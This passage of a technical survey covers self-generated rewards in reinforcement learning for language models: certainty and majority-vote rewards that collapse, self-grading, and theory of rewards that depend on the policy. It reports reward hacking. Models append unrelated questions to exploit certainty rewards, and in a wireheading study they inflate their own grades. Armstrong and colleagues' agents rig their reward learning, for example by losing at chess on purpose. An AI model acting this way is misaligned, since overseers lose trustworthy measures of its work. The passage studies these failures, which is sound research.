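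Longer training casts doubt on that conclusion. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept Intuitor's settings but trained for 300 updates, about six passes through MATH instead of one. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass and later fell, even though the reward came from the current model. The model trained on self-certainty had learned to append new, unrelated questions to its answers, much as an earlier model had done to exploit rewards from the frozen copy. Two entropy-based rewards failed sooner, and the models trained on them repeated themselves without solving the problem.

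### What the early gains consist of

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall with rewards based on self-certainty and two forms of entropy. For most untuned ("base") models, accuracy improved for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting point. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

They also separated two things that a benchmark score combines: whether the answer is right, and whether it appears in the required format. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B got 291 MATH500 problems right but formatted only 260 of those answers properly. After 20 updates, it got 289 right and formatted 288 of them. The score had risen by 28 although the model solved two fewer problems. After 40 updates it got 261 right, all in the required format. (Zhang and colleagues print 235 for this last total, but their own breakdown shows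 that 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

Better formatting could explain much of the smallest Intuitor model's improvement. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent, but before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Formatting explains less of the larger model's gains in programming, where reasoning before coding may really help.

Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often come where the model's uncertainty is high and its reasoning could change course. Training for certainty made these words rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 5.4 to 3.4 per cent over 80 updates. On this account, the model at first hesitates less and reaches an answer within the length limit, but later stops reconsidering its mistakes.

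### How certainty rises while accuracy falls to zero

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, and between updates 30 and 80 its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4 per cent to zero. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose.

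Like the household robot, a language model can raise its self-certainty by becoming more decisive, whether it is right or wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a certainty reward to train a small model separately on each of 25 problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind does without correct answers.) In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, training changed whether the preferred answer was correct, from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

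Lu and colleagues use a constructed example to show how the same reward can first help and then harm. A model has three possible answers to a question: a wrong answer that it usually gives with little certainty, the right answer, which it gives with more certainty, and a rare wrong answer that it gives with the most certainty. The table follows their formula as training proceeds, with the last row calculated for a later point in the same process.

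| Stage | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Accuracy at its peak | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Later | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At first, the right answer displaces the common mistake. Once that mistake is rare, the right answer competes mainly with another answer that the model states with even more certainty, and which the reward has favoured from the start. No update in the example exceeds a fixed size, so the collapse does not depend on unstable training. The example is much simpler than a real model, but it explains why an early gain is poor evidence that certainty will remain a good guide to the right answer.

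A model trained with Intuitor showed this failure on a problem about the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list. It then checked the incomplete list repeatedly and got the problem wrong. The wrong solution had a self-certainty of 101.6, higher than the 93.7 for an earlier version's correct solution.

### Repairing the certainty reward

Lu and colleagues suspected that the average loses too much information, since a few extremely certain passages can offset doubtful ones. Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and compares answers at ten points along this ranking. One answer beats another if its certainty is higher at eight or more of the ten points. An answer that beats at least three quarters of the others gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. SIF ignores answers shorter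 than 550 tokens and makes no update for a question if all the remaining answers get the same reward.

The table shows average percentage accuracy on twelve mathematics and science tests. The SIF column uses the model from the end of training, while the columns for the other trained models use the best version found during training, which gives those models an advantage.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
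|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF even beat training on correct answers with both Qwen models, but that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The control experiments are more informative. Giving a reward of 1 to the two answers with the highest average certainty, and 0 to the others, raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 75.9 per cent, but it fell to 6.1 per cent by the end. Discarding 40 per cent of answers at random left accuracy at 15.1 per cent. Fewer updates or simpler rewards alone therefore do not explain SIF's stability. However, SIF may only delay the collapse, since its training accuracy slipped from 75.2 to 71.1 per cent in the second half of the run, which lasted only 115 updates, and its reward still contains no evidence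 about correctness.

*PRISM* adds a separate process reward model to self-certainty. Like self-certainty, the process reward model failed as the only reward, because the policy gradually stopped putting its final answer in the required box and the automatic checker counted every unboxed answer as wrong. Self-certainty had taught the policy to follow this format. Ghimire and colleagues combined the two rewards and reported average scores about 34 per cent higher than Intuitor's on three mathematics tests. The combination stabilises training but gives up the original aim of relying on the language model alone.

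### Agreement among answers

Majority voting ignores the probabilities of tokens and looks only at final answers. The model answers a question $N$ times, and the most common answer stands in for the correct one:

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{ans}(y_i) = \text{maj}(y_1, \dots, y_N),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A language model can reward itself by treating its most common answer to a question as correct. If five of its eight attempts give the answer 12 and three give 15, the five each receive a reward of 1 and the three receive 0, even if 15 is right. The best-known version of this method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), often trains on the test questions without seeing their answers.

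He and colleagues work out what repeated voting does to a single question. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If each round of training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority of 60 per cent grows to 80, then 92, then 97 per cent. Real updates also increase the majority, but by less. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 as long as each update raises it and the majority answer never changes.

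This explains how voting can raise accuracy without any outside information. Suppose a test has four questions. The model answers three of them correctly 60 per cent of the time. It answers the fourth correctly 40 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 55 per cent. Once voting has made its answers to each question unanimous, it always gets the first three right and the fourth wrong, so its average rises to 75 per cent.

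In experiments, accuracy fell, although by this reasoning it should have levelled off. Training on majority answers matched or beat training on correct answers early on, but accuracy eventually deteriorated in nearly every setting that He and colleagues tried, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 updates. In a separate test with settings chosen to speed up collapse, they trained seven models until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agreed with the true ones, which took between 14 and 195 updates. By then, the models must have been agreeing on wrong answers to almost every question, including questions they had once usually got right. The theorem can't account for this, because it assumes that majorities don't change. Something the models learned on some questions must have changed their answers to others.

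Stability also depended on the size of the training set. Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues then trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, yet it improved on other mathematics tests. They suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises particular answers and its general behaviour hardly changes.

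Wrong votes still matter on larger sets. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that getting true answers mainly for the questions with wrong votes greatly reduced collapse. Together, the results suggest that wrong votes do the most harm when there are enough of them, on varied enough questions, to teach the model a general habit.

Collecting more votes reduces chance errors in a small sample but doesn't correct a bias in the model itself, a distinction made in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, a vote among three attempts is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among nine is wrong 73 per cent of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such false majorities become much more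 common on harder questions. It uses outside tools to check answers and gives more weight to the votes that pass. *From the Inside Out* (2026) adds a penalty that preserves variety among the answers. Agreement then grows more slowly and useful training lasts longer, but the penalty works the same way whether the majority is right or wrong.

### Written judgements

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no short final answer to vote on. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had the model mark its own answers in writing. The reward is the mark that the model gives when it reads the question and the answer together:

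$$r(x, y) = g, \qquad g \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, \text{marking instructions}).$$

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the marking instructions, under which an answer can earn up to five points. An answer gets one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question and a third for usefully answering its basic elements, with two more available. If one answer gets two points and another gets four, the model trains to prefer the one with four. It then writes and marks a new batch of answers.

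After three rounds of training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 outscored several leading models of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and also became better at judging answers. The method has done worse in mathematics, where *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes judging each step of the reasoning separately. The training also improves the model's answers without directly training it to judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes Meta-Rewarding, which addresses this by having the model judge its own judgements and train on the results.

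*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for this kind of training, but it represents the model's judgement as the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. This log-probability is another measure of certainty, so the guarantees may not hold when a model reads an answer and then writes a score for it.

### Grade inflation

When a language model marks its own work, the mark is text that the model produces, so training can change it directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested whether this leads to wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

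Two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from the grade's effect on the reward.

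When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Its grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 on average, compared with 0.55 when the grades had no effect. The size of each gap is hard to interpret because the quality measure counts overlap with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The difference between the two gaps is better evidence, as is the lower quality under self-grading than under outside grading. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Mistral-7B still got 75 per cent of simple sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and inflate its grades at the same time.

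In Africa and Ting's experiment, the same update trained the answer and the grade, so the easiest way for the model to get more reward was to write "1". Yuan and colleagues' method avoids this most direct form of the problem because it uses grades to choose between answers and doesn't reward the model for writing a high grade. The model can still learn to write answers that it overrates when judging.

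### Self-Guide: an assessment before each action

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, use written judgements during a task. Their method, Self-Guide, has an agent write a short assessment of its progress before every action. The assessment stays in view and can influence the action. In training, a positive assessment also earns +0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The total reward for an episode is

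$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is typically 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing, $r_t$ is the value of the assessment at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the assessments count.

The weight $\lambda$ is zero for the first 40 updates, while the agent learns to write assessments that help it act, using only the environment's reward. The weight then rises to 1 by update 50, stays there until update 70, and returns to zero by update 80.

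If $\lambda$ stayed at 1, training could favour long failures in which the agent assesses its own steps as positive. With a reward of 0.1 for each positive assessment and 1 for success, an agent that completes a task in ten steps, all assessed as positive, earns 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that wanders for 30 steps and fails, but assesses every step as positive, earns 3. Some extra rewards avoid this problem because they equal the change in a fixed score of the situation, so undoing progress cancels the earlier gain and the best policy stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that their assessments lack this property, and they return $\lambda$ to zero so that the final policy trains only on success in the environment.

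The table shows success rates in per cent on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores.

| Model | Environment reward only | With written guidance | With guidance also used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, nearly half the gain comes from writing the assessments, before they are used as reward. Using them as reward then raised the score from 91.4 to 96.9 percent, or seven more tasks if the test had 128, a size that fits all the percentages. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, using the assessments as reward added only 0.8 points for the same model. The full method still did best for all three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science tasks.

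### What keeps training from collapsing

Self-Guide and *PRISM* both use evidence besides the model's existing preferences. Yang and colleagues expect that, in general, the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to shared errors and exploitation.

A model does not need evidence from another model or a person to judge its answers if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A study by He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a calculation and then judged whether it was correct. Around update 200 the judgements became less accurate as the policy exploited them, but they recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a model already tuned to follow instructions rose from about 60 to over 80 per cent. An untuned model succeeded with only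 one of two versions of the checking instructions. Africa and Ting's summaries had no comparably simple check.

Without such evidence, the starting model largely determines how long training lasts. When the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on majority votes, almost none of its rewards were accurate by update 200, while more than 80 per cent were still accurate for a version with further training in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain success by high initial entropy, but He and colleagues take this result as evidence against that explanation, because the untuned model had higher entropy and collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible if an untuned model gains more at first because it has more formatting to learn, but then has to learn from less reliable preferences.

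Stopping early would preserve the initial gains, but the internal reward doesn't show when to stop. Ghimire et al. found almost no correlation between internal rewards and accuracy during training. He et al. propose using the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, and say that this requires no correct answers. Yet they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones, so recognising it by this definition requires correct answers, even though training on self-generated rewards does not.

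## What changes when the reward depends on the policy

Between updates of the reward model, the discriminator's parameters $\phi$ are constant, so each combination of label and trajectory earns a fixed reward. The policy then faces an ordinary decision problem, and a policy-gradient method can increase the average reward. After the next update to $\phi$, the same trajectory may earn a different reward. Because the objective changes during training, partly in response to changes in the policy, standard convergence results for a fixed objective no longer apply directly.

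Theorists have studied rewards that depend on the policy in work on convex Markov decision processes, performative reinforcement learning and bilevel optimisation. They had other applications in mind, and each theory only partly fits IRRL.

### Guarantees for a moving reward

Some goals require a reward that changes with the policy. Suppose a robot leaves its dock once a day to inspect one of two rooms, keeps no record of earlier visits, and should visit both rooms equally often. If a fixed reward is higher for one room, the best policy always goes to that room. If the reward is the same for both, all policies do equally well. So no fixed reward makes the even split the only best policy.

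*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals of this kind. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a weighted sum, $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$. In a convex Markov decision process, the goal is instead to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function of $d$, such as the distance from an even split. The method changes the reward after every round, giving more reward for whatever the earlier policies, taken together, have done too little. The robot then goes left one day and right the next. The average of these policies solves the problem, although no single day's policy does. In general, the error after $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, as long as the learning algorithm and the rule for setting rewards both do nearly as well over time as the best fixed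 choice in hindsight.

This guarantee covers an idealised version of GAIL, the imitation method, because the divergence between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's is convex. Because the rule for setting rewards uses the average of past behaviour, the guarantee also gives a reason to train an imitation discriminator on the behaviour of all the agent's past versions, as one method for language-model agents does. Skill discovery falls outside the guarantee because, as Zahavy and colleagues show, DIAYN maximises the same kind of divergence that GAIL minimises, and a convex function may have many local maxima, although any local minimum is global.

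*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies a more general setting, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities depend on the policy in use, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. The paper's simplest example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If $\theta$ is the probability of choosing $a$, then for one choice of constants the reward is $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ for $a$ and $0.5 + 0.2\theta$ for $b$. The best policy chooses $a$ a quarter of the time and has an average reward of 0.525 per step. Under that policy, the reward is 0.45 for $a$ and 0.55 for $b$, so a learner that treats these rewards as fixed will shift towards $b$ until it never chooses $a$, and its average reward will fall to 0.5.

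Always choosing $b$ is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other policy would earn more under the rewards this policy produces. Choosing $a$ a quarter of the time is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it earns the most once the rewards have responded. Repeated retraining is a way to find the stable policy, and Mandal and colleagues prove that it converges if the rewards and transitions change gradually with the policy and a penalty on concentrated behaviour is strong enough. With 10 states, a discount rate of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.1, their condition requires a penalty weight above 750,000, which would swamp any reward between 0 and 1.

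*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) later weakened these limits by giving the first algorithm that provably reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm tries slightly different policies and measures the reward for each after the environment has responded. In IRRL, the discriminator would have to adapt to each of these policies first, which would take a lot of computation. The proof also requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in the policy and that the policy be strongly rewarded for randomness.

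Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption that rewards change gradually. The learner updates its policy $T$ times, then picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each episode. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the highest possible return when no single reward exceeds 1. With the rewards left as they were, no single policy could beat this mixture by more than

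$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}} + \gamma H^3 \epsilon_P,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\epsilon_P$ measures how far the policy can move the transition probabilities. Only the second term stays as $T$ grows, and it doesn't involve the reward at all. In a typical IRRL task, the external world obeys the same rules whatever the discriminator has learned, so $\epsilon_P = 0$. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, $H$ is 10, and the bound is 0.83 after 10,000 updates and 0.083 after a million.

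The result is encouraging, but it assumes a small table of states and actions whose values the learner can observe exactly. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the current policy, whereas a discriminator's reward also depends on earlier policies.

A stable policy can also perform badly. In the earlier example, the policy looked at a blank corner because the discriminator interpreted the informative edge backwards. That policy is stable because looking at the edge would lower its reward. A skill learner that behaves identically for every skill number is also stable, and it has a perfectly accurate discriminator and a reward of zero everywhere. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem with forecasts that influence what they forecast. Such a forecast can be perfectly accurate about the situation it creates and still score very poorly.

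### The reward model's side of the problem

Bilevel optimisation starts from the reward model instead. The outer problem is to choose reward parameters $x$ that fit the data, and the inner problem is to find the best policy $\pi_x$ for that reward. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) applies this to human feedback. There, the policy produces the pairs that people compare, so the reward model is fitted to behaviour that it induced.

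Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, derive the full gradient. If $L_x(\tau)$ is the reward model's loss on a pair of clips $\tau$, and $\pi_x(\tau)$ stands for the probability of the actions in those clips, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L_x(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x L_x(\tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L_x(\tau)\,\nabla_x \log \pi_x(\tau)\right].$$

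Ordinary reward-model training uses only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x L_x(\tau)]$, which improves predictions on clips already collected. The other term accounts for how changing the reward changes the policy, and therefore the clips it produces.

Including that term isn't always desirable, because the reward model can then lower its loss by leading the policy to produce clips that are easy to compare. Suppose its loss is 0.3 when it compares a clumsy backflip with a good one and 0.65 when it compares two good ones. The extra term then pushes the reward model toward rewards that keep some backflips clumsy. A designer who wants good backflips may be better off with the incomplete gradient, which omits the term.

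*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) simplifies the calculation for language models. With a KL penalty, the best policy for any reward has a known formula, so the paper substitutes that formula into the outer problem and trains the policy directly. The term for the policy's effect on its own data remains. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave the first bounds on how much data bilevel methods need with parameterised policies. The amount grows as $1/\epsilon^3$ for a tolerated error of $\epsilon$. Saxena and colleagues reduced this to about $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data instead of eight.

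### Two kinds of dependence

All these theories treat the reward as some function of the policy, without asking why it depends on it. Bayes' rule separates two reasons.

In digit reading, the policy never receives the label. Let $h_t$ be everything the policy has observed before step $t$, $a_t$ the location it chooses and $o_t$ the glimpse it gets there. The probability of the whole trajectory, if the digit is $y$, is

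$$p(\tau \mid y) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, y).$$

The factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ are the same for every digit. They therefore cancel when Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior:

$$p(y \mid \tau) = \frac{p(y)\prod_t p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\prod_t p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, y')}.$$

The probability of each digit given a trajectory does not depend on the policy. If the left edge looks open, the probability of a 3 is 0.9, whether the policy looks there in every episode or one in a thousand. Training the policy changes which trajectories the discriminator receives, but not the correct probabilities for any of them.

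The cancellation works only if the discriminator receives the locations as well as the pixels, as RAM's classifier does. If it receives only the pixels, the correct prediction can depend on where the policy tends to look. Suppose an open edge looks the same as the blank corner. If the policy always looks at the edge, a blank patch means the digit is a 3 with probability 0.9. If it looks at the corner half the time, that probability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or about 0.63.

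In skill discovery, the policy receives the label $z$ and acts on it. If the discriminator observes the actions, the roles reverse. The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the skill number, so they cancel, and only the policy remains:

$$p(z \mid \tau) = \frac{p(z)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z')}.$$

Most methods hide the actions and let the discriminator observe a state. Zahavy and colleagues write the posterior for that case as

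$$p(z \mid s) = \frac{p(z)\,d^z(s)}{\sum_k p(k)\,d^k(s)},$$

where $d^z(s)$ is how often skill $z$ visits state $s$. Suppose all skills are equally likely, skill 5 ends beyond a certain door in 80 per cent of its episodes, skill 9 does so in 20 per cent, and no other skill does. The posterior for skill 5 beyond the door is 0.8. If skill 9 also rises to 80 per cent, the posterior falls to 0.5. A discriminator that was perfect before is now wrong, although nothing about the door has changed.

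The same test sorts other reward models.

| Reward model | What it estimates | Does the right answer change with the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | The digit, from glimpses and their locations | No |
| Human-preference model | Which of two clips a person prefers | No, if the person's standards stay the same |
| Curiosity predictor | The next observation, from the state and action | No |
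| Skill discriminator | The skill number, from the states visited | Yes |
| Imitation discriminator | Whether the policy or the demonstrator produced a step | Yes |

When the right answer is fixed, the reward stops changing once the discriminator has learned enough. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes a similar case for agents that keep refitting a model of the world to their own experience. If the model can represent the world accurately and every policy reaches every state, the policy affects how often the agent sees each transition but not what the model converges to. The main difficulty in attention is therefore coverage, as when the policy stops looking at the edge.

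The distinction also affects how to measure reward noise. In digit reading, Li and colleagues replaced the discriminator that was still learning with one already trained, and both discriminators had the same correct answers to learn. In skill discovery, an already trained discriminator would reward skill 5 for going wherever skill 5 went in the earlier run. Because the new policy would be copying the earlier skills instead of discovering its own, we could learn little about noise from an improvement in training.

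### Whether the policy gradient is still correct

For the logarithmic reward, a policy-gradient update can treat the reward as a constant without omitting any of the gradient, even if the posterior changes with the policy. Zahavy and colleagues differentiate the mutual information between skill and state, including the effect of each skill's visits on the posterior. The extra terms cancel because the posterior probabilities for a state always sum to 1. This leaves the usual reward, $\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, weighted by the skill's prior.

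A small case illustrates this. There are two equally likely skills. Skill 1 always ends in room A, and skill 2 ends in A a quarter of the time and otherwise in B. If skill 2 visits A slightly less often, three things change:

- Skill 2 earns more, because it is easier to recognise in B.
- Skill 1 earns more, because A now points to it more clearly.
- Skill 2 earns less on its remaining visits to A, where it has become rarer.

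The update includes only the direct gain from moving skill 2 to B. With the logarithmic reward, the other two effects cancel, so the average reward changes at a rate of 0.80 nats per unit of probability moved, with or without them.

They don't cancel for the linear reward that Li and colleagues recommend. In the same example, the update uses a rate of 0.40 for skill 2, but the average linear reward rises at 0.64. The update's direction is right here, but it can be wrong when there are many skills. Suppose a skill has a posterior of 0.5 in a state it shares with one other skill, and 0.45 in a state where the rest is split among dozens of skills that rarely visit. The linear reward is higher in the first state, but extra visits to the second would raise the average reward more, because they lower the posterior of any single other skill by less. The linear formula may still be the better choice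 early in training, when it is less sensitive to errors in the discriminator. The problem doesn't arise in digit reading, because the posterior for each trajectory is fixed.

These calculations assume a perfect discriminator. A real one takes time to adjust when the policy changes, and until it does, the policy is trained on rewards that reflect an earlier version of itself.

### When steering the reward model pays

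Counting the reward model's parameters $\phi$ as part of the state turns the moving problem back into a fixed one. The training program then becomes part of the environment. It updates $\phi$ from the policy's data by a fixed rule, and the reward is a fixed function of the state, the action and $\phi$. Ordinary theory applies again, though the state is now enormous.

The enlarged problem has a different solution, however. An agent that plans far enough ahead can now gain by choosing actions for their effect on $\phi$, which may be useful. In the example of the stuck pair, looking at the edge loses 0.78 nats on average while the discriminator misreads it, but gains 0.37 once the discriminator has learned. If 100 looks are enough to correct the discriminator, the agent loses at most 78 nats and about 211 later looks make up for it, so an agent with foresight would accept the early loss.

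Foresight helps there because the digit in the image doesn't depend on the agent, but it can do harm when the agent's behaviour determines what the reward model learns to reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. A *reward-learning process* gives a probability for each possible reward function $R$ after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The paper defines two properties that such a process may have.

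A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment. Each possible environment $\mu$ comes with its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the history serves only as evidence about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The policy cancels from $P(\mu \mid h)$ for the same reason that it cancels in digit reading.

A process is *unriggable* if the expected final reward function, averaged over histories, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If the agent's policy can change that average, the process is *riggable*.

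The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The rows of the table use the same process and differ only in the child's prior beliefs about the parents.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Property |
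|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. If the parents answer independently with the same odds, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the parents happen to disagree, the "right" career still depends on whom the child asked, and no other fact about that world determines it.

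A chess example shows why this can be a problem. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent should swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

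Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a limited converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, with the same observations and the same expected reward after every history. With independent parents, the equivalent process assigns the reward $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to a world where both would say "banker", and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to one where they would disagree. These rewards are worth 14.5 and 5.5. If the mother says "banker", the two worlds are equally likely and the average is 10, as before.

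The theorem doesn't show that unriggable processes are safe. The equivalent process gives the same expected rewards and so leads to the same behaviour, which means the chess agent still loses on purpose. Under the equivalent process, that behaviour counts as learning about a set of reward functions that no designer would have chosen.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The agent asks the mother, because that gives it 9 as a banker, while asking the father gives it 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have avoided this penalty, giving 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable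 process never sacrifices reward in this way. If a process is riggable, there is always some relabelling of its reward functions that leads to such a sacrifice.

### Pointless questions and questions avoided

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the example using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Money is one square north of the start, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions.

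They compared the standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which uses the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. The default policy here was to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
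|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a wasted trip because only an actual answer can fix its reward function, no matter how predictable that answer is. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would replace a half share in a reward of 10 with a reward of 1.

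The counterfactual remedy works for any reward-learning process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward function written on paper and sealed in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function and put it inside. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. But it then has to work out what would have happened, which was easy in the grid because there were few possible answers. Someone also has to choose a sensible default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so using the remedy means giving up some of the flexibility that makes human feedback attractive.

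Their categories apply to IRRL only with some care, because their agent maximises the final learned reward function, while an IRRL policy collects rewards from $\phi$ throughout training. In digit reading, the ideal discriminator is fixed, so the policy can influence only the errors of a discriminator that is still training. Skill discovery is riggable by design, since no fact about the world determines what skill 5 should be and the policy is supposed to determine it. Human feedback lies in between. People's preferences may be facts about the world, but the policy determines which behaviour they see and may change what they prefer.

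### What ordinary updates leave out

A strong reply to this worry is that the agents in the grid learned over whole episodes in which asking a question changed their reward, while a typical IRRL policy learns from episodes in which $\phi$ stays constant. REINFORCE uses only the return from the current episode, so an action gets no credit for making the discriminator give higher rewards in later episodes.

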